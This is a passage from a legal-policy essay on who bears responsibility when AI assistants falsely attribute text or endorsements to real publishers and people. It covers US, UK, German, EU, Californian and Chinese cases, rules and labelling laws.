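McMahon refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could add up to a violation, so she did not find that Cohere had confused anyone. Some commentary goes further than the ruling. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* reports that the court found nominative fair use "does not apply". Those words appear in one of the order's headings, but in the text beneath it McMahon calls herself "doubtful" that the doctrine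 applies and adds that she "need not and will not evaluate the merits". Law360 Canada's *Black box breaks open* treats the false designation of origin as something the court found. It also suggests that the model might fabricate a New Yorker article in response to a request about "the unknowability of the undecided voter". The order uses that request as an example of copying, in which Command allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a real New Yorker article.

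Cohere has since answered the complaint. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms, according to *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026). Motions for summary judgment, which let the judge rule on evidence instead of allegations, are due on 18 December 2026, according to the *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks these lawsuits.

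### Dastar and the question of authorship

Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as text. McMahon's answer centered on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied and edited the series, then sold it on video under its own name. Fox sued under section 43(a), complaining that Dastar had taken credit for Fox's work. Presenting someone else's goods as one's own is called reverse passing off.

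The Supreme Court ruled for Dastar, holding that the "origin" of goods in section 43(a) means the producer of the physical product, here the videotapes, and not the author of the ideas or words in it. Otherwise, authors could use trademark law to control works after their copyrights expired. Sellers would also have to trace and credit everyone who contributed to a work, which would be hopeless for the seller of a language model trained on billions of pages.

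McMahon read *Dastar* as barring only claims of reverse passing off over copied content. The publishers complained of the opposite, that Cohere had put their names on its own text. On that reading, *Dastar* bars a Lanham Act claim if an assistant prints Angwin's article without her name, but not if it prints its own article under her name.

That is the right result for invented articles, but other cases are harder. Superhuman sold Expert Review openly as its own product. A subscriber who thought Angwin had written a comment would have been mistaken about the comment's author but not about who made the software. Superhuman could argue that *Dastar* makes that mistake irrelevant. Angwin could reply that section 43(a) also covers false impressions of affiliation and approval. She has avoided the argument by suing under state law.

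In 2019 the US Copyright Office suggested that Congress undo part of *Dastar* by amending section 43(a) to cover false statements about who wrote a creative work, but Congress has not done so. The amendment would mainly help writers whose names others remove from their work. It would also make it clearer that a false byline can be unlawful even when the buyer knows which company made the product.

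### Britannica and the New York Times

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. Their *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity attributes invented text to them and misleads users by omitting material. In one of its examples, a user asked Perplexity to answer a question about Druids using only Britannica content, then asked for "the exact passages". Perplexity reproduced real paragraphs from Britannica's article but left out others without indicating the gaps. According to the complaint, this gave the false impression of a complete article.

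Such a claim has precedent. In 1976 the federal appeals court in New York sided with the comedy group Monty Python after the broadcaster ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme and showed the rest under the group's name. But the Druid example seems weak on a careful reading, since someone who asks for exact passages has not clearly asked for all of them. Perplexity could also have avoided the omission by copying the whole article, but that would have strengthened Britannica's copyright claim.

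Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) describes a November 2025 motion in which Perplexity challenged the copyright claim over outputs, blaming those outputs on users' "atypical usage". The motion did not challenge the trademark claim.

The same two publishers sued OpenAI in March 2026 after it turned down a licensing deal, Fortune (2026) reports. They allege that ChatGPT invents answers and credits them to Britannica or Merriam-Webster. According to The Decoder, they also complain more broadly that ChatGPT gives the false impression that Britannica has endorsed its use. The suit is still at an early stage. The law firm Reed Smith observes in *Citation frustration part II* that a claim of this kind doesn't depend on copying. It could succeed against a company that had licensed all of its training data. The firm advises developers not to display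 a publisher's name unless retrieval confirms that the output matches the source.

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. Its complaint includes an output that resembles the vitamin page. Asked for an essay on newspaper reports linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, an OpenAI model cited, by headline, a January 2020 Times article that the Times had never published. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the court let some of the news organizations' claims continue and dismissed others. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* expected the combined OpenAI cases to reach summary judgment on copyright in August 2026. At the end of that month, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still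 listed the Times's suit without marking it as settled.

The trademark claim in that suit is for dilution. Dilution law protects a famous mark against uses that weaken its distinctiveness or damage its reputation, even when nobody is confused. It is closer to the permission view, but it protects only owners whose names the general public already knows.

A dilution claim requires a famous mark, and fame can be hard to prove. The digital publisher Ziff Davis complained that OpenAI's models falsely credited content to it, and brought a dilution claim over seven marks. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) let the claim continue for only one of them, MASHABLE. The Mashable site had 12.9 million visitors a month, while some of the other six had up to 23.9 million. MASHABLE was treated differently mostly because Ziff Davis had described the site in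 its complaint as operating "under the MASHABLE Mark" and had not described the others that way.

The New York Times has also sued Perplexity, and in that suit it does claim confusion. It alleges that invented and incomplete content beside its marks makes users think it sponsored or approved the answers. Perplexity replies that the complaint's only example of invented text concerns Wirecutter, a review site whose trademarks, it argues, belong to a separate company. The other examples show a small "nytimes" link to a real article, which Perplexity calls "classic nominative fair use". In May 2026 the Times and the Chicago Tribune urged Judge Loretta Preska to reject Perplexity's attempt to narrow their suits, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

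Perplexity is right to defend accurate citations, because a search product that couldn't name its sources would be worse for readers and newspapers. But the defence applies only when the linked article contains the claim beside it. In the citation experiments described earlier, models sometimes cited passages that didn't contain the claim, and in those cases the link is itself a false attribution.

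### British law and the Getty watermarks

Under British law a person can object to a false byline without owning a trademark. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives everyone the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as its author. The attribution can be express or implied, and the right lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

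In 1998, the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case against the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, for false attribution and passing off. The paper had been running a spoof called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" with his photograph. The introduction to each column named the journalist who wrote it and explained that he was imagining what Clark might record. The judge thought the headline and photograph gave a false impression too strong for the correction below them to undo. A politician's "diary" written by an AI assistant could mislead people in the same way if the user publishes it under a similar heading.

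Section 84 covers only works, so a single invented sentence such as "I take these capsules every day" may be too short to qualify. In most cases the defendant must also have issued copies to the public or shown the work in public, and a private chat may not count as either.

In November 2025 the High Court in London decided a case about false signs of origin in images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a visible watermark with its name across its website previews. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures that included many of these previews, and early versions sometimes drew the Getty or iStock watermark, often garbled, on new images without being asked to. The model had learned that certain kinds of photographs tend to have those marks, much as a text model learns that supplement pages use the phrase "recommended by".

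Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that some of these images infringed Getty's trademarks, because a typical user could take the watermark to mean that the companies had a commercial link. She rejected Stability's argument that only the user who wrote the prompt was responsible, but described her findings as "extremely limited in scope". Getty's claims about later versions failed because it had no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with them. Its separate claim of damage to its reputation also failed. Unlike the American rulings, this one followed a full trial, and it suggests that publishers may find it harder to prove what users saw than to get past a motion to dismiss.

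### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC can act against deception whether or not the named party complains. Since April 2024 it has had a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. The rule prohibits falsely posing as a business or one of its officers, and misrepresenting affiliation with or endorsement by either. Both prohibitions cover implied as well as express claims, but only when the falsehood is "material", meaning likely to affect people's choices about goods or services. A company that breaks the rule can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

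The rule fits the vitamin page well. Its definition of a business includes non-profit bodies, so it covers the College. An "officer" can be an executive, an employee or an agent, so the rule also covers the College's president, at least when the page cites the president's position.

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses does not cover people in their own right. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes as a reason. It also considered making companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for unlawful impersonation. The extension was still a proposal when the agency held a hearing on it in January 2025, and it has not taken effect. The FTC can still pursue a fake personal endorsement under its general power over deceptive practices, but obtaining money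 from offenders is harder that way.

### Whether the confusion has to be real

None of these laws requires a claimant to produce a deceived customer at the outset. This is sensible, because deceived people usually don't know they have been deceived. Under section 43(a), a likelihood of confusion is enough, although by trial the claimant generally has to show that an appreciable number of consumers are likely to be confused. Companies often commission surveys to show this.

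A more serious difficulty is that people's beliefs depend partly on what companies usually do. McMahon counted the publishers' deals with other AI companies as a reason users might think Cohere had permission. As more publishers sign such deals, more users will assume that any name in an answer is licensed, so an unlicensed name will be more likely to confuse them. If everyone came to believe that companies always need permission to use a name, every use without permission would be misleading, and the second view would become the same as the first.

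In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), the law professors Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argued that confusion about who makes a product, or who is responsible for its quality, should count as it does now, while vaguer mistakes about sponsorship should count only if they affect what people buy. The FTC's materiality requirement has a similar effect. Under such a test, a reader's vague idea that Britannica has some arrangement with OpenAI would matter little, while a shopper's belief that the College had tested the capsules would matter a great deal.

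### An answer with only one reader

Trademark law developed around labels, and a misleading label looks the same to every shopper. But an assistant may write a false attribution only once, for one person. Cohere relied on this when it called each answer a one-off.

The argument would excuse almost anything an assistant produces, since most of its answers have one reader. Counting the answers together is more reasonable. If a model invents an article in response to one request in fifty, and a million people make such requests, about 20,000 of them receive a false article, even though no two articles are the same.

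If answers are counted together, the error rate matters, but outsiders can't see the private conversations needed to measure it. McMahon let the publishers rely on requests made by their own investigators. Perplexity reasonably argues that it needs to see such outputs in context to judge whether someone manipulated the system to get them. A few striking examples can show that an assistant is capable of false attribution, but not that it misleads many people.

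The single reader may also pass the text on to others. A student who hands in an essay with an invented New York Times article misleads a teacher, but a school essay isn't commerce, so the Times could not sue the student under the Lanham Act. The newspaper might be able to sue the company that sold the student the assistant, because under McMahon's reasoning the name appeared as part of a commercial service.

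### People without a trademark

Section 43(a) works best for a name that buyers already recognize. Well-known performers have used it against lookalikes and soundalikes, but the two voice actors in the *Lovo* case lost their federal trademark claims. A dilution claim requires even more fame.

Suppose the vitamin page quotes a real but little-known school nurse. Shoppers may trust a nurse as much as a celebrity, so the deception could be just as serious. The FTC could act against the vitamin company no matter whom the page named, but the nurse can't force it to. Defamation law, under which the radio host Mark Walters unsuccessfully sued OpenAI, protects people against false statements that damage their reputations, and a false endorsement of vitamin D rarely does that. In many US states the nurse would have a better case under the right of publicity, which doesn't depend on whether the quotation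 fooled anyone.

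## The view that responsibility lies with whoever asks for and publishes the text

Press officers often write a quotation before the person quoted has said anything. If the College had agreed to work with the vitamin company, the manager might ask an assistant for two sentences from its president, email them to the College, and print them once the president approved. A fraudster could make the same request and get the same draft. The two cases differ in the emails exchanged with the College, which the assistant never sees.

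People who hold the third view see an assistant as a writing tool and think that whoever asks for the text and publishes it should be responsible for it. AI companies have a commercial interest in agreeing, but the view also protects satirists, teachers and anyone with a difficult letter to write.

Honest writing often attributes words to someone who didn't write them. Alexander Hamilton drafted much of George Washington's Farewell Address, and lawyers draft statements for witnesses to correct and sign. The named party adopts the words by approving them, and readers of a presidential address mainly want to know what the president endorses. Historical role-play doesn't need approval. Thucydides told his readers that he had written his generals' speeches partly according to what each occasion seemed to demand, and a teacher who asks for an imaginary interview with Galileo is doing something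 similar. Users who ask for a letter to sign themselves are the named party and have clearly consented.

An assistant that refused all these requests would deny help to honest press officers and barely slow down fraudsters, who can write two sentences themselves. Asking whether the president had agreed wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart, because both would say yes. The manager can check by telephoning the College, and is therefore what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The manager also decides whether to publish the draft, which hasn't misled any shoppers before then.

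The comparison with a hired writer supports this view less than it seems to. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertising agencies and public relations firms may be liable for deceptive endorsements they helped create, if they knew or should have known of the deception. A human copywriter who invents the College's approval can't simply blame the client. Holders of the view can reply that a copywriter knows the client and can ask to see the signed letter, while an assistant may have only one line of instructions. That is a good reply when the manager asked for the endorsement, but not when the writer made it up unasked.

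### Parody and the Rogers test

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement for Campari in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The advertisement falsely attributed words and an endorsement to Falwell without his consent, though small print at the bottom called it a parody. A jury awarded him damages for emotional distress but found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact. In 1988 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure seeking such damages must show a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", which means knowing that it was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility.

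Trademark law has its own protection for expressive works, which began with a lawsuit over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. The film follows two Italian cabaret dancers who used to imitate Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued, and in 1989 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against her. Under the Rogers test, the title of an artistic work doesn't violate the Lanham Act unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. A survey had suggested that some people would think Rogers was involved in the film, but the court accepted that risk to protect free expression. Later courts also applied the test to the contents of works.

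The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2023, in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*. VIP sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, with the name "Bad Spaniels" on its label. The justices held unanimously that the Rogers test does not apply when a seller uses a trademark to tell buyers who makes its own goods. Courts could still consider the joke under the ordinary test, because people seldom mistake a good parody for the original. In 2025 the trial court found that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers but ruled against VIP because the toy damaged the whiskey's reputation.

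A novelist whose assistant writes a scene in which the College's president praises absurd capsules could still rely on the Rogers test, but the vitamin company could not, because a sales page isn't an expressive work. A chatbot sold under the name "Ask the College" would be similar to the dog toy, since it would use the College's name as its own brand. Whether the same sentence is lawful can therefore depend on who uses it and how, which is one of the better arguments for focusing on the user.

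European law gives less room to such uses. In September 2026 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Vlaams Belang, a Belgian party that had presented its immigration policy as the "IKEA plan". According to the court's press release (reproduced by the law firm Beckmann und Norda, 2026), national courts must weigh the party's freedom of expression against the trademark owner's rights. The court saw no sign that freedom of expression should take precedence where the party's only aim was to use the brand's reputation to spread its message.

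### Why civil-liberties groups oppose broad likeness laws

The First Amendment doesn't require a private company to help satirists, and a law that makes the company liable for what they produce gives it a reason to turn them away. Civil-liberties groups object to likeness laws largely because of this.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed a 2024 House bill called the No AI FRAUD Act because it thought the bill's definition of a likeness was wide enough to cover pictures of one's own children, recordings of political events, docudramas and political cartoons. It considers the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act worse than the previous one. That bill has exceptions for parody, criticism and documentaries, but EFF argues that exceptions mostly help speakers who can afford a lawsuit, while a platform that faces penalties will delete material before checking whether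 it's exempt. EFF also objects to rules that would push platforms to filter uploads, make some toolmakers liable, and let a complainant unmask an anonymous user through a court clerk, without a judge's review. It wants any new law to be narrow and to target particular harms.

These objections are strong against filters and takedown rules, which remove things people have chosen to say. They are much weaker against holding a company responsible for false endorsements its model adds unasked, because leaving out a sentence nobody wanted doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

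### Who causes the output

Copyright law provides a more technical argument for the third view, because a defendant infringes directly only by doing something that counts as making the copy. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to Cablevision, a cable company whose subscribers could record programmes on its servers. The court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy, much as a customer does at a shop with self-service photocopiers. Perplexity argues similarly against Britannica, attributing infringing answers to users' unusual requests.

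The comparison with a photocopier is imperfect because a photocopier's customer brings the book to be copied, while a user who types a short question supplies almost none of the text. The words come from the model or from documents the company's software retrieved.

Several courts have been unreceptive to this view. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics, partly because simple prompts were enough to produce them. In London, the judge in the Getty case rejected the same defence from Stability AI. In New York, Judge Stein let news publishers pursue the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users, so a company may still face a claim even if it persuades a court that the user made the copy. In the Cohere case, the publishers' trademark claims went ahead even though the publishers had requested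 the invented articles by name.

The Munich court relied on the prompts being simple, so the argument still has some force. If the manager dictates the president's false quotation and asks only for smoother wording, the manager has caused the falsehood.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling on an assistant's false statements about a person came in a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl was on its board, and the radio host Mark Walters was one of its spokesmen. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open Riehl's link. After more questions, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found this out within about 90 minutes and never published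 the claim.

Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasons at length.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received OpenAI's general warnings about mistakes. The conversation also included a warning that ChatGPT had no information from the period when the lawsuit began, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also stresses Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

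Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that the model would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake however much care it took. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but he had none. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure who had not shown actual malice. Walters had conceded that the output did him no actual harm.

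The result supports the third view more than the reasoning does. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI, OpenAI had argued that its output did not meet defamation law's requirement of publication. Cason's grounds were that Riehl was not fooled and OpenAI was not at fault, which is different from saying that the user was the speaker. The law firm Benesch, in *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), still treats it as unsettled whether the platform, the user or nobody "published" a statement generated in response to a prompt.

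The warnings also reached only the user, not shoppers on the vitamin page. If anything, they strengthen the case against the manager, who knew the draft might contain made-up claims and published it anyway, but they don't show that the AI company took enough care.

The negligence finding may not apply to many other cases either. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. A claimant with an expert witness, real losses and an earlier complaint that OpenAI had ignored would have a much better case than Walters did.

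### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A year later a German court reached nearly the opposite result. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the ordinary results, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a model writes from web pages. It began "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious practices, subscription traps and companies it had no connection with.

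The first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that concerned another business and did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained by letter and email, and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later.

On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that it had merely displayed other people's information, and that a search engine should have to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. German courts treat ordinary search results that way, but the judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. The model had summarised and evaluated the results in its own words, under its own headings, with advice on what customers should do. Above all, it had made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

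The court gave three further reasons for refusing Google the usual protection. People can use the internet without AI Overviews but could hardly manage without search results. Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. And if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the accusation.

That last reason is a serious problem for the third view. A person who types a company's name and accepts a suggested word has not asked for a false accusation or published anything, so under this view nobody is responsible for the accusation.

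Google also argued that readers know AI answers need checking and can follow the links. The judges replied that a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it by further research, just as a newspaper is liable for a headline even if readers could have checked it against the article. They added that if every overview needed checking, the feature would lose much of its usefulness. The Georgia court had given warnings far more weight, but Riehl had received several explicit ones, whereas nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable.

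The two cases also involved different remedies. Walters sought damages, which require fault under American defamation law. The publisher sought an order to stop, which does not depend on fault, according to the official German text, LG München I (2026). So a company could be careful enough to avoid damages in Georgia and still have to correct its output in Munich.

The publisher also wanted to prohibit the claim that it sold subscriptions "in an unethical manner", but Google won on this point because those words were in neither overview and readers could only have drawn that conclusion for themselves. Under German law, a court can forbid an implied message only if it is a factual claim that readers will inevitably infer. German law might therefore allow "In line with guidance from the College", although the phrase would probably fail the FTC's net impression test.

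Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general.

Another German court was more sympathetic. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents. In the court's view, users understand an AI Overview as a new format for search results, and Google doesn't steer the content, which depends on what other websites have published. The Munich judges, by contrast, had said that only Google could influence the algorithms.

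Both descriptions of Google's control are partly right, since Google builds the system but does not choose the sentence. The patent and trademark firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach, warning that providers would have a reason to suppress too much if they had to answer for every generated sentence as their own. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the rulings by pointing out that the perfume answers largely stayed within their sources, while the Munich overview went beyond them. The legal questions also differed, because the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The Munich reasoning seems the better guide for invented endorsements, since an endorsement the model made up has no other author.

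### Outputs nobody requested

People who hold this view can argue that the manager is responsible even when the model adds the College's recommendation unasked, because the manager read the draft and chose to print it. Advertisers have always had to check their copy, whoever wrote it, and someone who publishes a medical body's recommendation without looking for its source has been careless.

This reply shows that the manager is responsible to shoppers, but not that the manager alone is responsible. The law often holds two parties liable for one harm. The argument about effort now also favors holding the AI company responsible, because each manager has to notice a plausible sentence among many, while the company can spare every manager that work by training its model to leave out endorsements nobody supplied. Someone who holds the view could accept this and limit the view to names that users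 provide, which would make it much easier to defend.

### Personas that operators design

Subscribers to Expert Review didn't ask for Julia Angwin, and most of them published nothing under her name. The third view can account for this fairly easily by holding that the operator, Superhuman, asked for the text through its standing instructions and published it by showing it to customers.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's website chatbot had given a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

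The tool that generates shop pages is a harder case because one party asks for the text and another publishes it. The operator asks for the line claiming the College's approval, knowing that it has no permission from the College. The manager publishes the line without knowing that anyone asked for it. It would be unfair to let the operator pass all the blame to the manager merely because the manager published it.

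### Agents that send messages in a user's name

Some assistants now act as agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email without approval at each step. If the manager tells one to persuade fifty pharmacies to stock the capsules, it might send emails in the manager's name that say, "The College's president suggested I get in touch." The manager has agreed to the use of their own name, but the College has not agreed to be mentioned.

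Supporters can argue that people have long answered for those who act on their behalf. American law on electronic transactions already lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Someone who delegates fifty emails benefits from them and should bear the risk. Pharmacists also need to be able to hold the sender to the contents of the message.

That settles what the manager owes the pharmacists, but it removes much of the original reason for trusting the user to prevent the harm. The ghostwriting argument assumed that someone who knows whether permission exists also reads the draft before it goes out. Here the manager has that knowledge but never reads the message, and the agent writes it without knowing whether permission exists. An agent could restore this check by showing the manager any message that claims another party's approval before sending it, though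 that would lose some of the speed people use agents for.

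## The view that outputs should disclose their origin

An assistant that drafts the vitamin page can't tell whether the College approves of the capsules, but the company that runs the assistant knows that its model wrote the draft. People who hold the fourth view therefore want the rules to require every output to carry a sign that a machine produced it, regardless of what it contains or who asked for it.

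The sign may be a disclosure label that people can see or hear, a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can detect), or a provenance record (signed data attached to a file that states who or what made it). Josh Becker, a California state senator who co-wrote the state's law on the subject, compares provenance data to a "nutrition list", according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

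Disclosure is attractive mainly because it requires very little judgment. To apply a permission rule, someone has to find out whether the College's president agreed. To apply a rule against misleading people, someone has to predict what shoppers will think. A company can label every output without doing either of these things or guessing whether the manager is honest.

Disclosure also leaves people free to write what they like. A satirist can still get a mock advertisement, and a teacher an imagined interview with Galileo. In *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the law firm Paul, Weiss similarly interprets the European rules as requiring openness about AI rather than restricting it.

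Above all, a label on the finished page can inform readers whom the user never told about the AI's involvement. The warnings that ChatGPT gave Frederick Riehl could not do this. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, on a "right to know" whether AI has made or altered what people see, hear or read.

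### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied only since 2 August 2026. They divide duties between "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and "deployers", who use one professionally. The manager is a deployer and the AI company is usually the provider, though the operator of a website that generates shop pages may be a provider too.

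Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, while newer systems had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The rule now covers both old and new systems. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

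Deployers must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. For satire and fiction, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

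The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 that sets out how to do all this. It calls for providers to use several layers of marking, because any single layer can fail. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. On 20 July, the Commission published guidelines on what Article 50 covers.

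Very little of this would reach a shopper who reads the vitamin page. An AI-made photograph of the president holding the capsules would need a visible label, but that rule covers deepfakes, and a made-up sentence isn't one. AI-written text needs a label if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which a sales page may not do. Even if it did, the manager could avoid the label by reviewing the draft and taking responsibility for it. That exemption is sensible for a newspaper whose editors check quotations, but its wording doesn't require anyone to check the quotation with the College.

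### California and China

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed it to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the act with immediate effect.

CalMatters (2026) reproduces the new text of the California AI Transparency Act. The act used to cover only generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that the public can use in California. Where technically feasible, their makers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty,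 and each day counts as a separate violation. Duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and recorders begin a year later, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

The disclosure duties don't extend to text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also removed the requirement to offer users a visible label. If an assistant draws a copy of the College's crest for the vitamin page, the image must carry hidden data that a shopper could look up, but the sentence beside it requires no disclosure.

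Another new Californian law, SB 1050, requires a clear notice when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this as a digital human who is not recognisable as any real person. An advertisement would therefore need a notice if it featured an invented doctor praising the capsules, but not if it used an invented quotation from the College's real president, which would probably be more persuasive.

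China's rules come closest to what holders of this view want. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September that year. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, for services that could confuse the public, visible or audible labels as well. In text, the visible label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell readers when content is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated. People who publish such content must declare it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first explain the user's own duty to label and then keep a record for at least six months.

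### Chatbots that imply a medical licence

Some laws go beyond requiring disclosure of origin and prohibit a particular false impression. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. State law already barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "M.D.", and AB 489 extends those bans to the advertising and functions of AI systems. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce it, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

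If a chat window called "Dr. Lee" has a small badge that reads "AI", the badge discloses the origin and may be enough to keep users from thinking that a human doctor is typing. It probably doesn't justify using the title "Dr.", which still implies a licence that the software can't hold.

In 2026 the legislature also passed SB 903, a bill against offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues report that the bill would cover claims that the chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy". Illinois passed a similar law in 2025.

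These laws protect patients from false credentials but don't protect named parties from false endorsements. The company would probably violate AB 489 if the chat window on the vitamin page identified the assistant as one of the College's doctors. "The College recommends a daily capsule" doesn't violate it, because that is a claim of an institution's approval, not of a licensed person's care. Still, a rule against false implications seems a better model for the vitamin page than a rule about who wrote the text.

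### What a label costs the speaker

Disclosure rules leave speech only partly free, because a compulsory label makes people say something they might prefer not to say. The advertising industry opposed SB 1050, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost, *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026). That seems exaggerated for a short notice about an AI-generated performer. American courts have long allowed states to require plain factual statements in advertisements to prevent deception.

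Parody is a harder case, because explaining a joke at the start usually makes it worse. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". A new California law on election deepfakes allowed such parodies only with a label in letters at least as large as any others in the video. Kohls showed that the label would fill the whole screen of his video. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025, though a requirement for a smaller label might have survived.

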